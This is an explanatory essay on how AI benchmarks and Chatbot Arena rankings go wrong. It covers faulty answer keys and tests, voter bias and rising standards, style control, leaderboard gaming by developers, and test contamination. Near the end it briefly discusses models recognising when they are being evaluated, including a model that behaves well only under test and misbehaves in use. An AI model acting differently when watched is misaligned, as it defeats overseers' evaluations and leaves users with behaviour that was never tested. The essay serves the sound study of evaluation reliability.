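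The changes in models' scores better indicate how much the errors matter. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up roughly a quarter of the set, within the range of earlier estimates for chemistry and biology.

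The revised scores may be slightly too high. Zhai and colleagues had several leading models attempt each question eight times and flagged possible errors where the answers disagreed extremely with the key. Experts made the final decisions, but this kind of check is better at finding keys that mark models' correct answers wrong than keys that contain the same mistake as the models. Correcting more of the first kind than the second raises scores.

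### Tests that reject working code

The tests that grade programming benchmarks can be wrong too. SWE-bench is a set of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 public Python projects. A model is given the report or request and the code from before it was addressed, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

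Even that much expert review left many faults. OpenAI (2026), in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, this time with at least six engineers on each and a further team to confirm any problem. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One task asked for a drawing tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned. Working solutions that used any other name failed.
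- In 26, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The other seven had assorted problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are more common among those tasks, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. It could well be higher, because OpenAI's selection would tend to miss tests so lenient that they pass faulty code.

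If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists the benchmark, labeled "Flawed".

### Which errors average out

More votes can overcome random voting. Suppose a fifth of voters choose at random, whichever models they see. A model that careful voters prefer 57% of the time then wins 56% of its battles, and its lead shrinks from 50 rating points to 40. Telling that lead from an even match takes about 300 battles rather than 190. The random votes pull all the ratings closer together but don't change their order.

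Votes that consistently favour one style can reverse a ranking. Suppose careful voters prefer Model B to Model A in 54% of battles, but a tenth of all voters always choose A because its answers are more attractively laid out. B's share falls to 0.9 × 54%, or 48.6%, and A takes the lead. Collecting more votes would not correct this, and after about 5,000 battles the wrong order would be statistically significant. If a fifth of votes were cast at random instead, B would still be expected to lead, with 53.2%.

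A consistent bias is also harder to detect. Chiang and colleagues designed a test for careless or malicious voters that compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary ones. At its stricter setting, the test flagged 13 of the careless users and one ordinary user. But it can only find people who vote differently from everyone else, so if most voters prefer answers that are confident but wrong, it won't flag someone who shares that preference.

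Wrong answer keys usually affect all models in a similar way. If 15% of the keys are wrong and no model matches them, two models that answer 90% and 80% of questions correctly will score 76.5% and 68%. They are still ranked in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. Even a perfect model would score only 85%. Adding more questions written in the same way wouldn't help, because about 15% of those would have wrong keys too.

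The ranking of models can change when some have a better chance than others of matching a wrong answer key. On a multiple-choice question with a wrong key, a model that knows the answer always loses the point, while one that guesses among five options gains it a fifth of the time. Memorising published solutions gives a much larger advantage. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and in at least one case the model's reasoning drew on knowledge of a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6 points by which the benchmark's best score had risen in the preceding six months. Once models can solve nearly all the sound tasks, their results on the flawed ones can determine which model ranks first.

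Testers can correct an answer key once and then re-mark every model whose answers they have kept. Arena votes can't be corrected this way because the voter is no longer there to ask. An expert can re-mark the battle, but this adds a second opinion and doesn't show what the voter would have chosen after checking the facts. If the prompt asked for a poem, there may be no error to correct.

A corrected answer key only helps if people adopt it. Humanity's Last Exam now exists as the original, FutureHouse's vetted subset of chemistry and biology questions, and Alibaba's revision, and its organisers plan a regularly updated version. Scores from different versions can't be compared, because the same model scores 7 to 10 points higher on Alibaba's revision than on the original.

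## What the voting records show about votes and voters

Experts can regrade a few hundred battles, but Arena has released records of well over a million votes. Researchers can search these records for patterns that no single battle would reveal, such as a gradual rise in voters' standards or a general preference for long answers. The site chooses which models to compare, but nobody controls who votes, when they vote or what they ask, so any conclusion about the voters depends on how well researchers rule out other explanations.

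### Rising standards

Because Arena ratings are only relative, votes for "both are bad" show most directly whether answers were good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to test whether people judge the same models more harshly over time.

They started from a log of 1.8 million battles released in August 2024 by LMSYS, the research organisation then running the site. They kept the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 onwards in which neither model could have changed. Each model either was a dated version that its developer had published as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or had a fixed set of published weights. These models formed 2,231 different pairs.

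The main calculation gives every pair its own baseline and all pairs a common trend:

share of "both are bad" votes = baseline for the pair + b × months since May 2023

The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so b measures only how verdicts on the same pair changed over time. Chen and colleagues estimate b at 1.71 percentage points a month, with a margin of error of about 0.35. On average, 17.1% of votes rejected both answers. A simpler comparison also shows an increase. Fourteen pairs drew at least 50 votes both between May and October 2023 and between February and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for all 14 pairs, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

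The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one answer or the other, while ties hardly changed. Voters who picked an answer still picked the stronger model's about two thirds of the time. From January to August 2024, the period with 92% of the votes, the trend in that share was 0.00 points a month. The margin of error allows a total change of at most 1.9 points either way, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, but few people were voting then, and they were comparing a small set of early models.

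Both results make sense if voters reject a pair when even the better answer falls short of some threshold. A voter who would score two answers 6 and 5 out of 10 chooses the first if the threshold is 5.5, but rejects both if it is 7. Closer scrutiny would have the same effect as a higher threshold, because a voter who notices more flaws gives both answers lower scores. The votes don't show which is happening, and Chen and colleagues call both kinds of voter "pickier".

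### Pickier voters, new voters or harder prompts

The share could also have risen because people asked harder questions, developers or the site changed something, or more critical voters joined. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility by repeating the calculation on selected subsets of the votes.

| Possible cause | Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | All, adjusted for language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
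| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Changes in how developers ran the models | Pairs whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the site | Only votes between one edit of the page and the next | 1.03 |
| A different public | The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| A different public | The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

The evidence against harder prompts as the explanation for the trend is good but indirect, because the log contains no prompt text, only labels that a language model assigned to every prompt using the same criteria. Prompts could have become harder in ways the labels miss. Comparing votes on identical prompts would settle this, but the nearest available subset, prompts that recur very often, is too small. Its trend is 1.61 points a month, with a margin of error of 1.9. Chen and colleagues calculated that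 if unrecorded features of the prompts had shifted over time as strongly as the recorded ones, they could cancel the trend only if all features together explained about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the recorded ones do.

Individual voters' standards changed, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise. Among the 24,508 voter codes that appear in the log over at least a month, the rise is slightly steeper than it is overall. The strictest test, which compares votes by the same voter on the same pair, uses only 11,642 votes. Its margin is wide (roughly 1 to 3.6 points) but excludes zero.

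Later newcomers were harsher too. For a given pair, the chance that a voter's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived. These voters had no earlier recorded votes, so practice on the site can't easily explain the rise. They may have become used to better chatbots elsewhere, the explanation Chen and colleagues favour. They may also have been different kinds of people from the 2023 arrivals.

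It is plausible but unproven that better chatbots made voters harsher. The average strength of the models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the voting records equally well. Meeting a strong model in one battle didn't make voters harsher in the next, so if exposure to better models matters, it must work slowly.

### What moving standards do to the scores

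A site that tracked how often people rejected each model would have wrongly concluded that 17 of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes to check had become significantly worse. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the monthly drift on pairs that didn't include a given model, then subtracting it from that model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An arena could therefore report an absolute measure of satisfaction if it kept some old models in circulation as a reference.

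The models improved greatly during the study. A model drawn from the battles of August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6% of all battles) as at the start (19.4%). *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft that uses data released by Arena, reports a later fall in "both are bad" votes, from 18.8% of English battles in mid-2024 to 11.4% in April–July 2025. This fall doesn't show that voters became more lenient, because these are raw shares for different sets of models and the site got a new interface in May 2025. Answers may also have improved faster than voters' expectations.

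Rankings are more reliable than rejection rates because they depend on which answer voters prefer. The gaps between ratings are less reliable because they also depend on how often voters pick a winner. If 64% of votes on a pair of models are decisive, two thirds of those go to the stronger model, and every other vote counts as half a win for each side, as in Chen and colleagues' own ratings, the stronger model scores 60.7% and leads by 75 points. If the decisive share then falls to 50%, about the drop they estimate for January to August 2024, the lead shrinks to 58 points, even though the stronger model still wins two thirds of the decisive votes.

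### How two votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could delete to change the top of a ranking. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two (0.003%) made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Deleting a single vote changed which models made the top ten.

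Trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so the method uses a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry strengths to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much the gap between two closely ranked models would change if each vote counted slightly less.
3. Delete the votes that do most to hold the higher model above the lower one.
4. Fit the strengths again without those votes and check that the order has really changed.

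Upsets have the most influence. Other things being equal, a model's estimated strength moves nearly twice as much when it loses a match the formula gave it a 95% chance of winning as when it loses an even match. Both deleted votes were upsets in which the GPT-4 version in second place lost to models far below it on the list, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. The final step guarantees that every reported reversal is real, but the shortcut can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also have reversed the ranking.

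Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other arenas, two sports, and a human-judged version of MT-Bench. The last column gives the number of deletions that change which models share first place under Arena's old rule for shared ranks.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Deletions that change the leader | Share of the total | Deletions that change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
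| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | not tested |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | not tested |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

Two votes could decide first place in Chatbot Arena because the top two models were almost level. After removing the second-placed model's battles, Huang and colleagues had to delete 38 of the remaining votes to unseat the leader. A lead that two votes can reverse is far smaller than the ordinary margin of error. In 1,000 decisive battles between equal models, chance can move the number of wins by about 31 in either direction. If a leaderboard shows confidence intervals, readers can already see that they should treat these two models as tied.

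The deletions are also chosen to disrupt the ranking as much as possible. Deleting a model's most surprising defeats while keeping its rivals' defeats is bound to improve its position. When Huang and colleagues instead deleted 1% of the votes at random, or about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials.

Confidence intervals don't fully remove the sensitivity, since deleting 29 votes was enough to move another model into the group that shared first place. Any rule with a cut-off has cases close to it. The check is most useful when a lead looks statistically secure, because it can show whether the lead depends on a few odd votes. It also identifies those votes so that people can read them.

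MT-Bench was the most robust, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges, mostly graduate students, and its 80 carefully written questions. They may be right, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, and a short list is less likely to have two models nearly tied for first. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of having fewer models from the quality of the judging.

### Style control

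Odd votes matter little unless models are nearly tied, but a taste that many voters share can move a model a long way. Arena's main adjustment for such tastes is style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. It adds terms for the appearance of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − α − γz))

where α and β are the two models' strengths, as before, and γ measures how much length attracts votes. The difference in length is

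z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The full version also counts headings, lists and passages in bold.

A computer estimates γ and the strengths together. They can be separated because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. If a model does better against the same opponent when its answer is the longer one, γ is positive.

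Suppose A's answers are always twice as long as B's, so that z is 1/3, and A wins 55% of the time, a lead of 35 rating points. On the formula's scale, that lead is 0.2. If battles between other models give a γ of 0.9, length adds 0.3, more than the whole lead. At equal length, A would win 47.5% of the time and trail by 17 points.

Controlling for style changed the real rankings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang report in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with what was then the latest ChatGPT model. Of the style factors, length had by far the largest effect, followed by formatting. In April 2025, LMArena extended the method to tone by adding the number of emojis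 and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, as described in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

### When length is part of the quality

Style control assumes that the appearance of an answer is separate from its quality, which is often untrue. A model that shows its working on a reasoning problem writes a longer answer and may also be more likely to solve the problem correctly. A table can make a comparison of six phones easier to use. If voters choose long answers because they are more complete, γ absorbs that preference, and the adjustment removes credit the model earned. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they hoped to run randomised trials, in which voters might compare short and long versions of the same content.

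The adjustment can also remove too little, because it corrects only for the features in the formula. A model that wins votes by flattering people keeps that advantage until someone adds a term for flattery. A style-controlled rating estimates which model voters would prefer if the answers had the same style. It doesn't show which answers were correct, and users still have to read them at their actual length.

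Caoui's draft examines these tastes in more detail, using English votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. It estimates how an answer's features and the model's benchmark scores each affected the result. For the average voter, roughly 1,200 extra tokens helped an answer about as much as coming from a model 20 points higher on a 100-point index of benchmark results. Caoui warns that the length effect probably includes a preference for completeness. Voters also liked tables and bold text on average, especially when they wanted information or practical advice. In writing tasks, tables helped little and could even count against an answer.

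The formula in the draft allows voters' tastes to differ, and they differ far more over presentation than over ability. If tastes follow a bell curve, as the formula assumes, the estimates imply that about a quarter of voters prefer shorter answers and about 40% prefer answers without a table. Almost nobody prefers a model with lower benchmark scores. A different electorate might well disagree with Arena's about length and layout, and would be less likely to disagree about which models are more capable. But the estimates come from people who chose to visit Arena, and the wider public could differ from them over both presentation and ability.

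Between Caoui's two periods, the average length of answers rose from 563 to 995 tokens, the number of passages in bold from 6 to 18, and the share with emojis from 2% to 15%. Developers may have been writing for voters' tastes, or newer models may have given fuller answers for other reasons. Voters' tastes may be steadier. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the estimated effects of style stayed fairly stable in votes cast from April to July 2025.

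### Can the logs produce a ranking for each voter?

Voters' tastes may differ enough that each voter needs a separate leaderboard. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted one for each of the 115 people in an early Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the pooled ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They conclude that pooled rankings fail most individual users.

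The personal rankings are too noisy to support that. These voters typed an average of 59 different prompts each, and the dataset has 20 models. With one battle per prompt, each model would appear about six times. A win rate from six battles has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so even voters with identical tastes would produce very different rankings. The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 is another reason for caution, since both figures come from the same people's votes. A fairer test would split each person's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than the pooled ranking does. Caoui's approach avoids much of the problem by estimating how widely tastes vary across thousands of voters, without ranking the models for any individual voter.

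### What a log records about a voter

Each entry in the log that Chen and colleagues used contains the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt, the number of turns, and the lengths of the prompt and answers. It also has a code for the voter, which LMSYS derived from the device's network address and then scrambled. Two students on one university network may share a code, and one person may have different codes for a phone and a laptop. So some of the voters who seemed to become pickier may have been different people at the same address.

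The codes show how unevenly people vote. There are 491,867 codes for 1.8 million battles, an average of fewer than four votes each, but the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on unchanged models. These frequent voters have far more weight in an arena's result than they would in an election. They didn't cause the rise in "both are bad" votes, which was almost as steep (1.65 points a month) without them.

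Later data contain less information about individual voters. The 140,000 conversations that Arena released in July 2025 include their full text, but the listed fields identify only a session. Researchers can follow someone through one session, which in one case ran to 118 votes, but they can't use that release to repeat the test of whether the same voter becomes harsher over several months.

Neither log has a field for age, country of upbringing or expertise. Language is a weak guide to where voters grew up, because English accounts for 57% of the votes on unchanged models and people in Lagos, Mumbai and Chicago might all have typed those prompts. The time of a vote may hint at a time zone, but the logs can't distinguish someone voting at 3 a.m. from someone voting during the day on another continent. Caoui describes the voters as researchers, engineers and technically minded early adopters,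 which is plausible, but the logs don't record occupation.

Where the text is available, voters sometimes describe themselves. One of the two votes that decided first place in Huang and colleagues' dataset came from someone who asked for "challenging c++ projects" and mentioned being a computer science student. The student chose a list made up mostly of general AI projects over one tailored to C++. The log doesn't record whether the student wanted to work in AI, skimmed the answers or clicked the wrong button, and a vote cast to help a particular company would look the same in it.

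## Audits and experiments on gaming and test leakage

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Arena omits unreleased models' battles from its published voting data, so those data show little of what developers do before a launch. A developer can try to raise a model's static benchmark score by training it on the questions. To raise an arena rating, it can tune the model's answers to voters' tastes, test many versions and release the best, or train on conversations from the site.

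### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models with downloadable weights. One of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but users who tried it couldn't see why. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, an article from the news site 404 Media, reports that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". According to Surge AI, when asked for the time, the tuned version responded with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but didn't give the time.

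Arena published more than 2,000 battles so that people could see what voters had chosen. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have been clearer about having customised the entry for human preference. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to TechCrunch. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

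The votes for the tuned version were real, and its rating may well have been a fair measure of how much voters liked it. The rating misled people because they downloaded a different version. A developer can also report a tuned version's score on a static benchmark, but anyone with the released weights and the questions can rerun the test and get the lower score. An arena has to collect a thousand or more new votes before it can rate the released version.

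Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer whose model joins the leaderboard before its launch must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

### An audit by a competitor

Later in April 2025, Singh and colleagues published their audit, which combined records of about 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. By this count, Meta tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4 came out, plus 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none. According to the conference version of *The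 Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 private versions then made one model public, which ranked second.

The counts are approximate because models can misidentify their makers. The data were also collected during the run-up to Llama 4, so they probably overstate how active Meta usually is compared with its rivals.

Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere or its research arm. Cohere sells language models and enters them on the same leaderboard, so it could gain from a change in the rules. The researchers disclose this and explain that they began asking questions when one of their own models seemed to be getting too few battles.

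In its published reply, Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies tested more because they built more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including those that handle images, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Arena also rejected the charge that private testing was an unstated policy, saying its rules had been public since March 2024. The post from that month (LMSYS, 2024) does mention "preview testing". But Arena promised to state explicitly in future that everyone may test several versions, which suggests the old wording hadn't made this clear.

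### How much luck the best of many versions has

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the middle, so the best-scoring version will look about 20 points too strong by luck alone. For comparison, 19 points separated first place from fourth in one snapshot of Arena's text leaderboard.

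The size of the effect depends much more on the number of votes than on the number of versions. The table uses standard errors of about 10 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000, estimated from the margins in that snapshot.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected luck of the best, 1,000 votes each | Expected luck of the best, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 9 points |
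| 27 | 20 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

Arena itself estimates that luck adds 11 points with 50 versions and 3,000 votes, so there is little disagreement about the size of the effect. Arena adds that the advantage shrinks as the released model collects new votes. If a 20-point advantage comes from 1,000 votes, 2,000 new votes would reduce it to about 7 points, and 9,000 new votes would reduce it to 2. Discarding the votes from before the launch would remove it immediately.

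The dispute is mostly about a simulation in the audit. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, objects that the gain depends entirely on how widely the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose themselves. This objection is sound, because a gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck alone would produce that much spread only if each version had about 150 votes, far fewer than the 1,000 Arena now requires.

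Real versions do differ in quality, though, and the developer gains from that too. Suppose true quality and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-scoring of 27 versions will then score about 28 points above the average, half from luck and half from quality. New votes will remove the 14 points due to luck but leave the 14 due to quality. Arena considers the remaining gain legitimate because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see it as an unfair advantage over a developer that enters one version. They also doubt that a version chosen this way is better for anyone except Arena's voters.

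They also tried the method on the live site. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The 17-point gap is unremarkable, as Arena replied, because its margin of error is about 30 points. A developer could still have kept the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points.

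In its first response to the audit, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found the response disappointing, because a developer that has seen all the scores can release the highest-scoring model.

### The value of visitors' conversations

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs a model through its own online service receives every prompt Arena sends the model. Developers whose models run elsewhere can often get only public data, or must ask Arena for a fifth of the conversations involving their models. In its experiment, Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one version and 19.4% with three.

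Singh and colleagues estimated from each company's share of battles that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data, Google 19.2%, and 83 models with downloadable weights a combined 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles in a day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the largest companies often have several of them.

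Arena also disputed the audit's figure of about 9% for open-source models, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The audit's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the other downloadable models brings its total to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

Arena data from one month can help a model with the next month's prompts because visitors repeat prompts. In 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Arena sent to Cohere, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. A live arena therefore also has a leakage problem, though a much smaller one than a test whose questions never change.

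To measure how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model for the same number of steps, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. Each copy then answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from difficult Arena prompts, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
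|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Scores on Arena-style prompts more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge of exam subjects, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. Arena objected that no human voted in this experiment, so it can't show a 112% improvement on the real leaderboard. ArenaHard's rankings reportedly have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena-style prompts.

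The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on Arena conversations learns something the experiment's judge rewards. It is weaker evidence of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a test and does no better elsewhere. A model could become much better at answering open-ended requests without scoring higher on a multiple-choice exam. A test on users' requests from another chat service would have been more informative. A leading developer would probably gain less than the experiment suggests, since most of the gain came from the first 30% of Arena data and a company with its own popular chatbot already has plenty of similar conversations.

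### Retired models and the rules since 2025

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models were getting almost no battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired. Retirement was somewhat more common among models with downloadable weights (88%) and fully open-source models (89%) than among proprietary ones (80%).

A retired model keeps its old results while visitors' prompts change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In one of the audit's simulations, Model B beats Model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another. If they meet equally often on both kinds, B wins 55% of their battles. If D retires before the second kind becomes common, it keeps a win rate near 10% against B, which lowers its rating. The simulations show that retirement can change how models rank, but Singh and colleagues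 didn't measure how much it had changed the real leaderboard.

They made five recommendations. Arena's current rules adopt one of them in full.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested version's score, with no retractions | No. Arena reports anonymous results privately, and the developer can withdraw a model. Tests of public models run to the end. |
| Cap private versions, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap. Developers may test several if Arena has capacity. |
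| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No. Arena may retire a model if, for example, it has a newer version or several developers offer cheaper, better ones. |
| Choose the pairings that reduce uncertainty most | No. Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and visitors' experience. |
| List every retired model | Yes. |

Arena has changed how it labels scores that may be high by luck. In its 2025 reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional until the released model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Under the current rules, Arena marks the score of any model tested anonymously before its release as preliminary until it has "enough" new votes, a number the rules don't specify.

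Arena's rules are still changing. The 30 April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allowed developers to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, which gave them an easy way to tune a model's style for voters. The current text no longer mentions this option. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with developers to help improve their models, so developers that test more versions also get more data.

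### Rigged votes

People can also manipulate an arena by rigging its votes. Singh and colleagues cite several studies showing that someone could identify which model wrote an anonymous answer and vote accordingly, at low cost. Arena's defences include automated checks for bots, limits on votes from one network address, and a search for suspicious voting patterns. Singh and colleagues had no access to the raw votes and didn't investigate whether anyone had rigged the real leaderboard. They warned that Arena tells developers when a test begins and what codename their model has, which would help a dishonest developer find its own model. Someone cheating on a static benchmark would have to target the questions, the answers or the marking program, since there are no votes to rig.

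### How leaked questions raise a benchmark score

Contamination can happen without any intention to cheat. Developers train models on text from across the web, where people copy, translate and discuss popular tests. If a model could solve a share p of the questions unaided and has memorised a random share c, its expected score is

p + c(1 − p)

Memorising a fifth of the questions raises a model's score from 70% to 76%, or from 90% to 92%. If two models with those scores have both memorised the same questions, they keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16. If only one model has memorised them, the order can change. A model that would have scored 80% scores 84% and overtakes an uncontaminated model at 82%.

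Testers can estimate the effect of leakage by writing a twin test, a new set of questions as similar as possible to the old one, and comparing a model's scores on the two. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 arithmetic problems designed to match GSM-8K. Several families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. For sets of this size and scores around 80%, chance explains a gap of only about 3 points. The models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the wording of GSM-8K's problems, as they would if they had memorised some of it.

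A twin test works only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, because otherwise an uncontaminated model would also score lower. The GSM1k team checked the difficulty by comparing how often people solved the questions in each set, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real mathematics competitions soon after the problems came out, instead of using specially written matching versions of existing problems. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose results developers often quoted. Faulty tasks can also expose a leak, as when GPT-5.2 solved SWE-bench Verified tasks that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone.

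Midha (2025), an investor in Arena, argues in *Investing in LMArena* that static benchmarks are contaminated as soon as they are published. GSM1k is evidence against a claim this broad, because the leading models did about equally well on it and on GSM-8K, which had been public for more than two years. Publication makes contamination possible, but the effect on a particular score can range from nothing to several points.

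### Private and refreshed tests

Keeping test questions secret stops them from spreading on the web, but developers can still see them. A tester who uses a company's online service has to send it the questions, just as Arena sends it visitors' prompts, and rely on the company's promise not to train on them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key.

Other testers keep replacing the questions. LiveCodeBench, which began in 2024, collects programming problems from contests and records when each one appeared, so testers can score a model using only problems published after its training data ends. But each new set may be harder or easier than the last, so a score of 60% this year can't be compared with 65% last year until someone runs the same model on both sets.

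Arena's users supply new prompts for free, and Arena ranks old and new models together by using the opponents they share. It therefore doesn't have to rerun every model on the new prompts, but the ranking depends on old votes still predicting how the models compare on those prompts.

### When a model recognises a test

Arena made a broader case against fixed tests when it announced new investment in October 2026. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, the argument is that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model detects that it is being tested. In another Chinese report, *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, 杨 (2026) describes static benchmarks as failing once models have adapted to them. These are different problems, because a model can adapt to a test through training without detecting that it is being tested, and it can also detect a test it has never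 seen.

Recognizing an arithmetic test won't help a model that can't do the arithmetic. Recognition matters more when the score depends on how the model behaves, such as whether it reports that it failed to finish a task. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and then misbehave in use. New questions wouldn't solve this if they still looked like test questions.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that models had some ability to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The study measured whether models could tell the difference when asked, not whether they behaved differently as a result.

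Arena's argument is strongest for prompts from people with real problems, which should be harder to recognise. But many visitors come to try models out. Singh and colleagues mention puzzles such as counting the letter r in "strawberry", which few people would ask for any other reason. A model could learn to recognise prompts like these and answer them in the style that wins votes.

### Who pays for the rankings

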